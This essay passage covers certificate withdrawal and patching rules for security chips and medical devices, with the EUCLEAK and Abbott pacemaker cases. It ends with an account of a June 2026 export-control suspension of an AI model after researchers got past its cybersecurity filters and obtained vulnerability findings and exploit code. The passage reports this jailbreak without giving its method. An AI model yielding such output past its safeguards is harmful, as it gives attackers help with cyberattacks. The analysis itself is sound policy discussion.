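- If the vulnerability is not residual and nobody can fix it, the certification body must withdraw the certificate.

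The obligation to withdraw a certificate is much firmer than the general right to revoke one that BSI reserves. But it depends on an analysis by the holder, which has an interest in finding that an attack is too difficult to take into account or that a fix is possible. The certification body can ask for all the relevant information, and the national authority can investigate if it has sufficient reason to believe that a product no longer complies, but both would first need to know enough to become suspicious.

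In a review under Article 13, the certification body can confirm the certificate, withdraw it, or replace it with a new one. The new certificate can have either the same scope and a later expiry date or a different scope. The holder can request a review, but the certification body can also start one for "other justified reasons", so the manufacturer does not control whether a review happens.

The certification body may suspend the certificate while the holder works on a remedy. Article 30 limits a suspension to 42 days. The national authority can extend this to a total of one year in justified cases. While the certificate is suspended, the holder must stop advertising the product as certified. It must also tell purchasers and the public about the suspension and the reasons for it, leaving out anything that would create a security risk. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, shows on its website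 whether each certificate is in force, suspended, withdrawn or expired.

Article 30 also states that a suspension does not affect the validity of the certificate. If a buyer's contract requires only a valid certificate, a supplier whose certificate is suspended could argue that it still meets the contract, even though it may no longer promote the product as certified. A contract that requires a certificate "in force and not suspended" would avoid this argument.

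The regulation is vaguer about how quickly the holder must act. For ordinary failures to meet the requirements, the certification body gives the holder no more than 30 days to propose a remedy, but Article 28 excludes vulnerabilities from this rule. The holder instead has a period "appropriate for the exploitability and criticality" of the flaw. A 30-day limit applies if the certification body finds that the holder has neglected its duties on vulnerabilities. The flexible period is useful because some flaws take much longer to understand than others, but a relying party cannot tell from the regulation when an answer is due.

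### Checks that the manufacturer has not requested

Article 25 requires national authorities to sample at least 4% of EUCC certificates each year. They choose the sample using a risk assessment and can ask the certification body to carry out an additional review following the re-assessment procedure. If an authority chose 4% at random each year, a certificate would have about an 18% chance (1 − 0.96^5) of being sampled at least once in five years. Authorities can improve on random selection by concentrating on products that are widely used or similar to one already broken. Still, most certificates could reach their end date without being sampled.

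The re-assessment follows the international method, with the same laboratory focusing on the attacks that have changed. But the holder cannot keep the result private, because the report goes to the national authority and to ENISA for publication.

The original regulation did not specify which decisions could follow a failed re-assessment. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025) amended the scheme on 8 December 2025 to require the certification body to withdraw the certificate in that case, though it may issue a new one with a different scope. If a product passes under the amended scheme, the certification body confirms its certificate or replaces it with one that lasts longer.

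This closes the gap in the international rules, under which a sponsor that publishes a failure can keep its certificate. The amendment also applies new technical guidance to re-assessments that begin after the guidance takes effect, unless the Commission provides otherwise. For example, an updated guide to rating attacks on smartcards would apply to an old chip that comes back for re-assessment, and the manufacturer could not insist on the ratings in force when it first sought certification.

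### The patch dilemma

A manufacturer that discovers an exploitable flaw normally wants to fix it as soon as possible. But a certificate applies to a specific version of a product, and the fix creates a new one. Until the certification body approves the new version, customers have to choose between a vulnerable version that is certified and a patched one that isn't.

Suppose an insurer requires an office building to use certified card readers. In March a researcher shows that the certified version of the reader, 1.0, accepts copied cards, and in April the manufacturer releases version 1.1, which rejects them. If the owner installs version 1.1, the insurer could refuse to pay after a burglary because that version has no certificate. If the owner keeps version 1.0, the reader is still certified, but a burglar can open the door with a copied card.

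Maintenance would be the quickest way to bring version 1.1 under the certificate. The CCDB allows this for some bug fixes but warns that a fix's effect on assurance is unpredictable, so it can count as either a minor or a major change. The EU's 2025 amendment is stricter. It defines a major change as one that "may adversely impact the assurance" in the certificate, and its preamble includes fixing an exploitable vulnerability as an example. Major changes require re-evaluation, so the most urgent repairs generally have to follow the slower procedure. Meanwhile, the holder has committed under Article 9 to ensuring that products sold with reference to the certificate are strictly identical to the certified one.

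Certification bodies have good reason to be cautious about urgent patches. A developer who rewrites security code under pressure can introduce a new flaw or block only the attack that the researcher demonstrated. If certification bodies approved every urgent patch on the developer's word, a certificate would gradually come to cover code that no laboratory had examined.

However, the customer's alternative to the patched version is one that attackers already know how to break. The customer would be worse off with the patch only if it introduced a flaw at least as serious and attackers found that flaw before the laboratory finished its work. That can happen, but it seems a much smaller risk than leaving a known flaw unpatched.

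Annex IV.4 of the European Commission's regulation partly solves this problem. A manufacturer can include its procedure for issuing patches in the original certification. The laboratory checks that the manufacturer has built the update mechanism as described and that it works. It also checks that the certified part is separate enough that changes elsewhere in the product don't affect its security. The certification report includes the outcome, so buyers can check in advance whether the manufacturer has an approved way to send urgent fixes.

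With an approved procedure, the holder can apply a patch and then has five working days to take the next step:

| What the patch does | What the holder must do within five working days | Effect on the certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Changes functions outside the certified part | Report the patch to the certification body | None |
| Makes a minor change that the procedure foresaw | Send the patch to the laboratory for review | The certification body acts on a new version of the certificate |
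| Fixes a confirmed vulnerability with critical effects on security | Send the patch to the laboratory for re-evaluation | The certification body starts work on certifying the patched product |

For a critical vulnerability, the holder may deploy the patch while the laboratory is re-evaluating it. The five-day limit applies to submitting the patch, and the regulation sets no deadline for the laboratory to finish.

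A major change that fixes a newly discovered but non-critical vulnerability still has to go through an ordinary review, so a moderately serious flaw could stay open longer than a critical one. This may be acceptable if the difference in risk is large, but the regulation does not define "critical effects", so manufacturers and certification bodies have to decide what counts as critical.

In the card-reader example, an approved patch procedure would let the manufacturer distribute version 1.1 in April. The building would be safer immediately, but the certificate would still name version 1.0, so the owner would have to persuade the insurer to accept a patched reader that was still being re-evaluated. The EU rules can remove the manufacturer's reason to delay the patch, but contracts may still require a certified version.

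### ROCA and EUCLEAK

Two failures in Infineon's security chips differed in whether an attacker needed physical access. ROCA, which researchers disclosed in 2017, was a flaw in how an Infineon software library generated keys for RSA, a widely used encryption method. An attacker could work out a private key from the matching public key without touching the chip. EUCLEAK, which Thomas Roche published in 2024, requires physical access to the device. It can reveal the secret key the device uses to create digital signatures, which would allow an attacker to clone the device.

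GCVE's *FKIE_CVE-2024-45678* (2024), an entry in a vulnerability database, lists two affected Yubico product lines: YubiKey 5 login keys with firmware older than version 5.7.0, and YubiHSM 2 security modules with firmware older than 2.4.0. According to the entry, other products that use the Infineon library may also be affected. SC Media reports that Roche began the disclosure process on 19 April 2024 and that Infineon confirmed on 26 July, 98 days later, that it had implemented and tested a patch for the library. The flaw became public in early September.

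The flaw had probably been there for more than 14 years. A reader's comment on Schneier on Security's *YubiKey Side-Channel Attack* (2024) quotes an estimate from Roche's paper that the chips and the vulnerable part of the library went through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations between 2010 and 2024, all at AVA_VAN level 4 or 5. There were also slightly fewer than 30 maintenances. These could not be expected to find the flaw because they do not look for new attacks, but it is harder to explain why the evaluations missed it.

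If each evaluation had an independent 5% chance of finding the flaw, the chance that all 80 would miss it would be 0.95^80, or less than 2%. Either the chance was far below 5% or the evaluations were not independent, and both are plausible. Laboratories look mainly for weaknesses they have learned to recognise, and they reuse earlier results for unchanged parts of a product. Reuse saves a lot of work, but it can carry an oversight from one certificate to the next.

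More frequent re-assessment would probably not have helped before 2024. A laboratory that re-tested the chips every year, as BSI recommends for some users, would have applied the attacks known that year and could well have passed the chips every time. Re-assessment becomes useful once someone discovers a new attack, because other laboratories then know what to look for and can check every product that might share the flaw.

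The German authorities had to do this after EUCLEAK. heise online reported that BSI had issued three new certificates for Infineon's trusted platform modules, chips that store keys securely in computers and other devices. The certificates covered versions with updated software, because the modules met the security criteria only with the update. BSI was still analysing other products based on Infineon's chips and libraries, in coordination with manufacturers and test centres.

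The flaw affects products that rely on a particular signature function in the library, so a certification body could not simply have withdrawn every certificate that involved an Infineon chip. Some versions of the German identity card contain Infineon chips, for example, but BSI announced in mid-September that the cards were not vulnerable. Someone has to examine how each product uses the chip, which takes time, and meanwhile buyers cannot tell from the chip's name alone whether their product is safe.

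Common severity ratings are also a poor substitute for this work, because a flaw rated medium-risk can still contradict a high-level certificate. heise online's *Yubikey cloning attack* gives EUCLEAK a medium-risk score of 4.9 on CVSS, a general scale from 0 to 10 for the severity of vulnerabilities. That may be about right for an ordinary office computer, since few people will be targeted by a thief with a laboratory. But a certificate at AVA_VAN level 5 is supposed to provide confidence against very capable attackers, and buyers pay for such chips because they expect some of those attackers to have physical access.

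The risk may also grow after publication. *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* (Kondziela, 2025) describes how the security company NCC Group set out to reproduce EUCLEAK in late 2024. Each successful reproduction makes an attack less dependent on the skill of the person who discovered it, so the effort calculation is worth repeating some time after a discovery, particularly if the holder first concluded that the attack was too difficult to matter.

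If the EUCC had applied in April 2024, Infineon would have had to analyse the flaw against its certificates, report any probable effect on conformity and warn the holders of dependent certificates. The regulation does not say whether 98 days would have been an acceptable time to produce a tested patch. The certification body would have reviewed the remedy and the certificate for products that could receive the patch, and would have had to withdraw the certificate for products with an exploitable flaw that nobody could fix.

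Withdrawing the certificates would warn new buyers, but existing owners would still have those products. A holder must notify purchasers when a certification body suspends a certificate, but Article 14, which covers withdrawal, does not require this. It requires the certification body to inform the national authority and ENISA. Article 39 requires the holder to register publicly known flaws that it has remedied, but does not clearly cover flaws without a remedy. An owner might therefore have to check ENISA's website to learn of the withdrawal.

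## Medical devices: patching without a new approval

In the United States, the manufacturer of a medical device can usually fix a security flaw without asking the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) first, because the FDA doesn't normally review routine security patches. Hospitals therefore rarely have to choose between an approved device with a known flaw and a patched device without approval. The EUCC's patch rules only partly remove that choice. The drawback is that the manufacturer decides how dangerous the flaw is, and most of what happens next depends on that decision.

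The FDA admits devices to the market in two main ways, and neither kind of decision has an expiry date. It "clears" most moderate-risk devices after the manufacturer shows, in a submission called a 510(k), that they are substantially equivalent to a device already on sale. It "approves" the riskiest devices, such as pacemakers, after examining the evidence that they are safe and effective.

### What section 524B requires

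Congress added section 524B to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act in December 2022. The section, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Ensuring cybersecurity of devices*, applies to "cyber devices", which contain software, can connect to the internet and have features that could be vulnerable to attack. The FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) interprets the ability to connect broadly, so that a device with a USB port qualifies even if the manufacturer never meant it to go online.

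Anyone who asks the FDA to clear or approve a cyber device must:

- submit a plan to monitor, identify and address vulnerabilities after the device goes on sale, including a procedure for coordinating disclosure;
- issue patches for "known unacceptable vulnerabilities" on a regular cycle that the manufacturer can justify;
- issue patches for critical vulnerabilities that could cause uncontrolled risks as soon as possible, outside that cycle;
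- provide a software bill of materials, which lists the commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf components in the device.

The list of components makes it quicker to find which devices contain a faulty software library. It doesn't show whether a device uses the library in a dangerous way. BSI had to work that out product by product after EUCLEAK.

The section took effect on 29 March 2023. According to *It's the Law Now* (Won and Shapiro, 2023), it has been part of the FDA's "refuse to accept" checklist since 1 October 2023, so the agency can turn away a submission that lacks the required information.

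Congress did not set a deadline in days for any of these duties. The plan must address vulnerabilities in "a reasonable time", and the FDA recommends that manufacturers include a timeline for developing and releasing patches and explain the reasons for it. This lets the agency question a slow schedule before the device goes on sale, when the manufacturer has the most reason to improve it.

The duties fall on manufacturers that make a submission, so they may not cover older devices. A bedside monitor that the FDA cleared in 2015 could stay in use for years without a plan under section 524B if its manufacturer never changes it enough to need a new submission. An airworthiness directive, by contrast, covers every aircraft it names, whatever its age. Congress did specify that section 524B doesn't reduce the FDA's existing powers, including those over devices already on the market.

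### Which guidance applies in late 2026

Manufacturers have to read two FDA documents together. *Postmarket Management of Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2016) explains what to do about a vulnerability in a device already in use. The 2026 guidance covers what to submit before a device goes into use, and refers manufacturers to the 2016 document for how to sort vulnerabilities and report fixes.

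The newer document is dated 3 February 2026, and the FDA's web page for it lists it as final and as replacing a June 2025 version. The revision changed little. Al-Faruque's *FDA reissues cybersecurity guidance to align with QMSR* (2026) reports that it replaces references to the agency's old quality rules with references to the new ones. According to DLA Piper's *FDA issues revised cybersecurity premarket submission guidance* (2026), the FDA issued it as "Level 2" guidance, the category for minor changes and clarifications. Bloomberg Government's *FDA Cyber Guidance Sets Priorities for Medical Device Companies* (2026) still treated it as current in June 2026.

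Neither document is binding, so a manufacturer may take a different approach if it satisfies the law, including Section 524B. The FDA considers failure to meet that section's patching requirements a prohibited act.

### Controlled and uncontrolled risk

When a manufacturer learns of a vulnerability, the FDA wants it to assess how easily someone could exploit the flaw and how badly that could hurt a patient. The manufacturer can combine the two in a matrix of exploitability against severity. The FDA's example severity scale has five levels, from negligible (inconvenience or temporary discomfort) to catastrophic (death).

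The manufacturer then classifies the risk as controlled if the remaining chance of patient harm is acceptably low, and uncontrolled if it is not. The FDA accepts that some cases will be unclear but still recommends choosing one of the two. This makes sense because the manufacturer must decide whether to treat the fix as urgent.

In two of the FDA's examples, somebody reports that a device has an unused open communication port, but the risk is classified differently. One device has a design feature that stops an attacker from loading unauthorised software without physical access, and the manufacturer finds the risk controlled. The other device has no such protection, so an attacker could remotely load software that affects how it treats or monitors a patient. That risk is uncontrolled, even though nobody has been hurt.

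The FDA counts only physical harm to patients in this assessment. In another example, a researcher publishes working attack code for database software in a laboratory analyser. An intruder could read patients' health information but not alter it, so the manufacturer classes the risk as controlled. Privacy law may still apply, but a hospital cannot judge from a "controlled" rating how well a device protects its data.

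Exploitability is the harder half of the assessment. According to the FDA, manufacturers that lack data traditionally use a reasonable worst-case estimate or set the probability of harm to one. The agency accepts both methods but suggests a scoring system such as the CVSS severity scale. If every probability is one, a manufacturer can rank flaws only by severity and cannot tell which of two potentially fatal flaws to fix first. A score can help rank them, but it may depend partly on whether working attack code exists, which can change suddenly.

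In its 2026 guidance, the FDA also warns manufacturers against judging a software fault only by how often it occurs in normal use. An occasional fault may be acceptable as an ordinary defect, but an attacker who learns to trigger it could make it happen continuously, and the FDA notes that this could make the risk unacceptable. The airworthiness calculation described earlier has the same weakness.

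### The 30-day and 60-day steps

Manufacturers must fix uncontrolled risks as quickly as possible and normally have to report them to the FDA under Part 806, the regulation on corrections and removals. In the 2016 guidance, the FDA offered not to enforce the reporting requirement if a manufacturer meets four conditions:

1. It knows of no deaths or serious adverse events associated with the vulnerability.
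2. Within 30 days of learning of the vulnerability, it tells customers, identifies interim protections and develops a plan to bring the risk down to an acceptable level.
3. Within 60 days of learning of it, it fixes the vulnerability, validates the change and distributes the fix.
4. It actively participates in an organisation through which companies share information about vulnerabilities, and passes on what it tells customers.

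The interim protections are "compensating controls", measures that users can take outside the device's design. For instance, a hospital might disconnect an infusion pump from the network if the pump can work safely without it. The FDA says a control should not introduce more risk than the vulnerability it addresses.

The 60-day limit is a condition for exemption from reporting, not a legal deadline to patch. A manufacturer that misses it loses the exemption and must still fix the flaw. If an uncontrolled risk is left unremedied, the FDA may consider the device to be in violation of the Act and can then take enforcement action.

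The limits sensibly start when the manufacturer learns of the vulnerability, so, unlike the 24-hour deadline in aviation, they include the time it spends investigating.

The arrangement gives manufacturers a reason to act quickly and share what they know. But it also means that the FDA may receive no Part 806 report about a serious flaw that a manufacturer handled well. A manufacturer that wrongly classes a risk as controlled has no 30-day or 60-day deadline to meet. It therefore has an interest in classing the risk that way, just as an EUCC certificate holder has an interest in the result when it analyses its own product. For approved devices that require periodic reports, the FDA at least sees the manufacturer's conclusions in the annual report.

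### When a patch needs review, and when it is a recall

The danger a fix removes determines whether the manufacturer must report it, but the need for FDA permission depends on how much the fix changes the device. The size of a change doesn't indicate the danger, since a tiny code correction can remove a deadly risk and a change of operating system can address a flaw that endangers nobody.

| | The fix does not significantly change the device | The fix significantly changes the device |
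|---|---|---|
| **Controlled risk** | Usually no Part 806 report and no review | Review before release |
| **Uncontrolled risk** | Part 806 report, unless the manufacturer meets the four conditions | Review before release, and a report on the same terms |

The FDA treats most security patches as routine enhancements, because they strengthen a device without changing what it does for the patient. Reviewing each one would give attackers more time to exploit the flaw and take reviewers away from new devices. The manufacturer must still validate the patch, including checking that it doesn't create new risks.

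For a cleared device, a manufacturer needs a new 510(k) if the fix significantly changes the design, components, manufacturing method or intended use. The FDA's examples of changes that may require a submission include a different encryption or authentication algorithm, new connectivity features and a new way of delivering updates. A manufacturer might well make some of these changes in response to an attack. Since 1998 the FDA has had a more efficient route, the Special 510(k), for certain changes that need a submission.

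New attacks can also raise the standard for new devices without affecting the clearance of older ones. In an example from the 2026 guidance, a manufacturer seeks clearance for nursing station alarm software that lacks the encryption needed to protect it against a recently identified threat. The FDA would probably refuse clearance if further data did not resolve the problem, because the software would be riskier than the older product it is compared with. The example does not call for removing the older product from the market.

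A fix counts as a recall when the manufacturer makes it to reduce a risk to health or to correct a violation of the Act. The device may stay with the patient throughout. A routine patch for a controlled risk is not a recall, even if the manufacturer sends it to thousands of hospitals ahead of schedule.

European law draws a similar line. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, an independent "notified body" certifies most devices that carry more than a low risk. If that body has assessed a particular device's technical documentation, the manufacturer needs its approval for changes that could affect the device's safety and performance or its conditions of use. The rule is stricter for devices still sold under certificates from the older directives, which lose their transitional status if the manufacturer significantly changes their design or intended purpose. Official European guidance generally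 does not count security updates as significant, so a manufacturer can patch one of these older devices without having it certified under the new regulation.

### The Abbott pacemakers: when the patch has a risk of its own

In August 2016 Muddy Waters, an investment firm and short seller that profits when a company's share price falls, published a report alleging security flaws in St. Jude Medical's cardiac devices. St. Jude sued the firm for defamation. According to The Washington Times (2017), Abbott released a first software update in January 2017, shortly after buying St. Jude. An update for the pacemakers themselves followed in August, about a year after the report.

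The FDA's *Firmware Update to Address Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities* (2017) confirmed that someone with commercially available equipment could gain access to the pacemakers and drain the battery or make the device pace the heart wrongly. About 465,000 people in the United States had an affected pacemaker, and the FDA knew of no patient harmed through the flaws.

The FDA approved the update before its release and classed it as a recall. Patients had to visit a clinic, where the installation took about three minutes. During that time the pacemaker ran in a backup mode at 67 beats per minute. Earlier St. Jude updates had occasionally gone wrong, and the FDA published the rates, which make it possible to estimate what would happen if every affected patient in the country had the update:

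| What goes wrong | Rate in earlier updates | Expected cases among 465,000 patients |
|---|---|---|
| The update is incomplete and the old firmware reloads | 0.161% | 749 |
| The pacemaker loses its programmed settings | 0.023% | 107 |
| The pacemaker stops working completely | 0.003% | 14 |

The 14 complete failures are the main harm from the update, because the first problem leaves the patient roughly as they were before it, and a doctor can restore lost settings from a copy.

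Suppose that a successful attack would be as harmful as a complete failure, and that the update would prevent it. A patient then benefits from the update if the chance of a successful attack over the pacemaker's remaining life is above 0.003%, or 30 in a million. If the pacemaker will last another ten years, the break-even chance is about three in a million per year. If it will need replacing in a year, the break-even chance is 30 in a million for that year. A patient with a new pacemaker therefore has more reason to update than one whose pacemaker battery is nearly empty, which fits the FDA's advice to consider the age of the device.

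A failed update is likely to be less dangerous than an attack, because it happens in a clinic in front of medical staff, whereas an attack could happen anywhere. The FDA also suggested that patients who depend on their pacemaker have the update where temporary pacing was readily available. If these precautions made a failed update only a tenth as dangerous as an attack, the break-even chance of an attack over the life of the device would fall to about one in 330,000.

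Nobody could say whether the chance of an attack was above or below these figures. The Department of Homeland Security thought an attacker would need a high level of skill, and there were no known attacks. The chance also differs greatly between patients, because attackers choose their victims. A head of government is much more likely to be attacked than a retired teacher with the same pacemaker, although the update is equally risky for both.

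The FDA left patients and their doctors to decide whether to install the update, and to discuss it at the next regular visit. The FDA and Abbott advised against removing the pacemakers as a precaution. Leaving patients the choice seems right, because a patient who refuses the update mainly endangers themselves. An airline cannot decline an airworthiness directive, but an unsafe aircraft endangers passengers who had no say. Patients do need to be told if attacks become easier, because a refusal that was reasonable in 2017 might not stay reasonable.

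### The Contec monitor: a warning without a patch

Hospitals sometimes learn of a flaw before a patch exists. In January 2025 the FDA and CISA warned about the CMS8000, a monitor from the Chinese company Contec that displays patients' vital signs. An unauthorised person could control the monitor remotely, and its software could send patient data to an outside address. No patch was available at the time.

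The FDA told people who relied on remote monitoring to stop using the monitor and find an alternative. Anyone who needed only the bedside display could keep using it with the network cable unplugged and the wireless connection switched off.

Disconnecting a monitor from the network is a compensating control that can work well against a remote attacker, but it also removes a function that may be the reason for having the monitor. If a nurse watches twenty patients from a central station, disconnecting their monitors means that somebody has to walk from bed to bed and may reach a patient in trouble too late. In an example in the FDA's 2016 guidance, a manufacturer tells hospitals to disconnect a device within 30 days, recognises that this is not a long-term solution, and supplies a patch within 60. Contec's customers also had to disconnect their monitors, but they had no date for a patch.

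A pacemaker patient who accepted the Abbott update faced a small, measured chance of failure during one clinic visit, whereas a hospital that disconnects its monitors must work without the connection every day until a patch or a replacement arrives. A disconnection that is clearly worthwhile for a week may therefore not be worthwhile for a year. A safety warning does not cancel a device's clearance, so a purchasing department that checked only whether the FDA had cleared the monitor would not have learned of the warning.

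### From release to installation

A manufacturer can meet the 60-day condition by distributing a fix, even if many hospitals have not installed it. The FDA expects the manufacturer to follow up with users after that, but patients are protected only once the fix is installed on the device.

The Abbott update shows how large the difference can be. *The Case for a Hippocratic Oath for Connected Medical Devices*, which argues that software updates should be routine, cites a study in which 25% of patients received the update at their next clinic visit. At the same rate nationwide, about 350,000 pacemakers would still have had the old firmware after that visit. Some patients and doctors probably deliberately chose to refuse or wait, so the figure doesn't measure delay alone.

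The study also observed no pacing failures, which is reassuring but adds little to what we knew from the earlier failure rate. If complete failures occur in 0.003% of updates, a study would need about 100,000 updates to have a 95% chance of observing at least one.

Pacemaker patients attend regular check-ups, where doctors can install a patch. There is no equivalent appointment for an infusion pump, and staff may have to find it on a busy ward and take it out of use before patching it. The Abbott figure is therefore a poor guide to how long other devices stay unpatched.

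In its 2026 guidance, the FDA recommends that manufacturers record the share of identified vulnerabilities they have patched, the time from identifying a vulnerability to patching it, and the time from the patch's release to its full installation in the field. Manufacturers should include these figures in new submissions and in annual reports for approved devices. They should give the installation time only "to the extent known", because they may be unable to see what hospitals have installed. The figures would also help hospitals choose between suppliers, but the recommendation doesn't extend to publishing them.

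Manufacturers eventually stop patching their devices. The FDA recommends that they tell users when support will end, if known, and warn them that the security risk will probably grow after that. The end-of-support date is more useful to a buyer than the end date on a Common Criteria certificate, because it shows how long the manufacturer will keep repairing the product. A hospital that expects to use a scanner for 15 years can ask what will happen if support ends after eight.

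### Approving changes in advance

Some changes to a device are significant enough to need review, but can be predicted and reviewed in advance. In December 2022, Congress also added section 515C to the same Act to cover these changes. A manufacturer can submit a "predetermined change control plan" with its device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can later make the changes it describes without a new submission. The FDA finalised guidance on such plans for AI-enabled device software in December 2024.

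The FDA recommends that a plan for AI software contain three parts:

- **A description of the modifications.** This lists the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make, such as retraining the model to work with images from another type of scanner.
- **A modification protocol.** This explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release the update. It sets the performance the new version must reach before release.
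- **An impact assessment.** This weighs the benefits and risks of each change, and of the changes in combination, and explains how the protocol keeps the risks under control.

The plan must be narrow enough for the FDA to judge future versions before they exist. A promise to "improve accuracy as new data become available" would be too vague to show which changes it allowed or when one had failed. The device must also be safe and effective without the planned changes, so a manufacturer cannot use a plan to sell an inadequate product now and fix it later.

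A change falls outside the plan if the plan does not describe it, if it gives the device a new intended use, if the manufacturer departs from the protocol, or if the new version misses the agreed performance. A change outside the plan does not automatically need review. The manufacturer applies the ordinary test of significance, and most security patches are clearly not significant enough to need review. Rewriting the plan itself generally requires a new submission.

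Suppose a program looks for tumours in chest X-rays. Its plan allows the manufacturer to retrain the model on images from new scanners, as long as it still finds at least 95% of the tumours in a fixed test set and raises no more false alarms than before. Two years later, a researcher shows that small changes to an image file can make the program miss a tumour.

The manufacturer could respond by retraining the model on altered images. The plan mentions only new scanners, so it does not cover this retraining, even if the new version finds 97% of the tumours in the test set. The test set also contains no altered images, so it cannot show whether the repair worked. A better plan would have included retraining against newly discovered manipulations and required testing each new version on fresh examples of the manipulation as well as on the original set.

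Even that plan would cover only attacks that retraining can fix. If the manufacturer instead had to add a separate program to check each image for tampering, it would be changing the product's structure in a way the FDA had not assessed. The manufacturer could describe such a program in its original plan, but only if it had thought of the attack, or a similar one, before the researcher did.

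## The Fable 5 suspension of June 2026, judged by the three sets of rules

In June 2026 the US government restricted Claude Fable 5 after learning of a jailbreak, and Anthropic took the model offline for all users for about 18 days. Fable 5 held no safety certificate, so there was no certified claim to compare the jailbreak with. The government used export controls, which are designed to limit foreign access to technology, not to fix faulty safeguards. Nobody had decided in advance who should judge the flaw, how quickly, or under what conditions the model could return. The rules for aircraft, security products and medical devices would have answered at least some of these questions.

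### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic launched Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June, together with Claude Mythos 5, which uses the same underlying model. Fable 5 is for the general public, and its filters pass requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which lacks the cybersecurity filters, only to a small group of security firms and infrastructure providers.

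The launch announcement included some claims that could appear in a safety certificate. Outside testers competing for rewards had found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. Another tester sent Fable 5 single harmful requests about cyberattacks, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and it complied with none of them. Anthropic never claimed that the filters were unbeatable, and it disclosed that the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a short period of testing.

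A person close to the company said the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). If so, the approval was private and gave customers no published claim to rely on.

Two days after the launch, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly told officials that Fable 5's safeguards could be bypassed. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic. Officials spent much of Friday 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, joined three calls with them, according to Hindustan Times' *90-min ultimatum, tense calls, wellness retreat*, which relays Politico's reporting. Amodei argued that the officials had misunderstood the problem.

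The two sides disagree about how those hours went. In NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act*, a White House official called export controls "a last resort after begging them for hours", while Anthropic complained of a 90-minute deadline to take the models down. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that another official blamed the company's "recklessness" in addressing vulnerabilities.

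The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern time. It required a licence before any "foreign person", anywhere in the world, could have either model, and it applied "until further notice", according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). It also covered foreigners in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Simon Willison's blog post *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), named after Anthropic's announcement, includes the log of a script that messaged the model about once a minute. His access ended at 9:59 pm, less than five hours after the order arrived.

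### An export control used as a recall

The order was an "is informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department tells a single company that it needs a licence. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies two legal grounds. One is a power to control emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other is a rule for items that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

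The department had never before treated an AI model itself as controlled technology, and in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 it had said that using cloud software remotely is not an export. A customer with employees in Canada has sued to overturn the order, arguing in part that it exceeds the government's powers. Andrew Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, explains that export controls are based on the assumption that something crosses a border, but a hosted model stays on American servers and only access to it crosses.

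The order was aimed at foreigners, but it also shut out Americans. It covered Mythos 5 as well, even though that model didn't have the filters the jailbreak defeated. An order aimed at the flaw would have named only Fable 5 and described what Anthropic had to correct.

Four members of Congress asked the department on 18 June what evidence it had required, what criteria it would use to lift the order, and who would decide (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). A month later Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to. He said the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" (S&P Global, 2026).

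### How serious the jailbreak was

The letter's stated concern was that foreign military intelligence could use the models. The jailbreak is relevant because Fable 5 was open to the public, so if its filters failed badly enough, a foreign agency could get Mythos-level help with cyberattacks through an ordinary account. Officials reportedly also suspected that a group linked to China had already used the same method. *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic's AI model*, in the Financial Express, relays this claim from Semafor and adds that the evidence for it is unclear. Anthropic replied that officials had never raised the claim with the company, which blocks access from inside China.

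Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same evening, described the jailbreak as narrow. It said the company had seen a demonstration that found a few minor, previously known software flaws, which other public models could also find. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) added that Amazon's researchers had got the model to identify a number of vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. It said Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tested, including its much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

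Anthropic ran these comparisons itself and had a lot to gain from the result, but it has some outside support. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, who appears to be the only outside expert to have read Amazon's report, wrote that the findings "should never have triggered an export control" (quoted by thezvi, in *The Once And Future Fable #3*). More than 80 security executives and experts also backed Anthropic in an open letter, though this is weaker evidence because most of them had presumably not seen the report.

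If the comparisons are right, the jailbreak gave attackers little that they could not already get, so it probably did little damage. The safeguard still failed. Anthropic accepts that the researchers obtained something its filters were set to block, though it calls the behaviour a borderline case that the filters block out of caution.

Given the evidence, I think a short pause was defensible only as a precaution, because on the Friday afternoon nobody could rule out that the technique would unlock more, and a developer can reverse a mistaken pause. An 18-day suspension with no stated condition for ending it is harder to defend, particularly as security teams lost a tool they were using to find and fix flaws.

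### How the suspension ended

On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. Engadget's *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* cites a Semafor report that there were more than 100 of them. Fable 5 stayed offline, so the version with fewer safeguards came back first. That makes sense only if the government was relying on its choice of users to keep the model safe. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) said it was unclear how Anthropic had resolved the original concerns.

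Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, citing an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the two models (Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Fable 5 returned the next day. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman report for Reuters that the government can reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances change or if Anthropic breaks its commitments, which include reporting malicious activity to the government.

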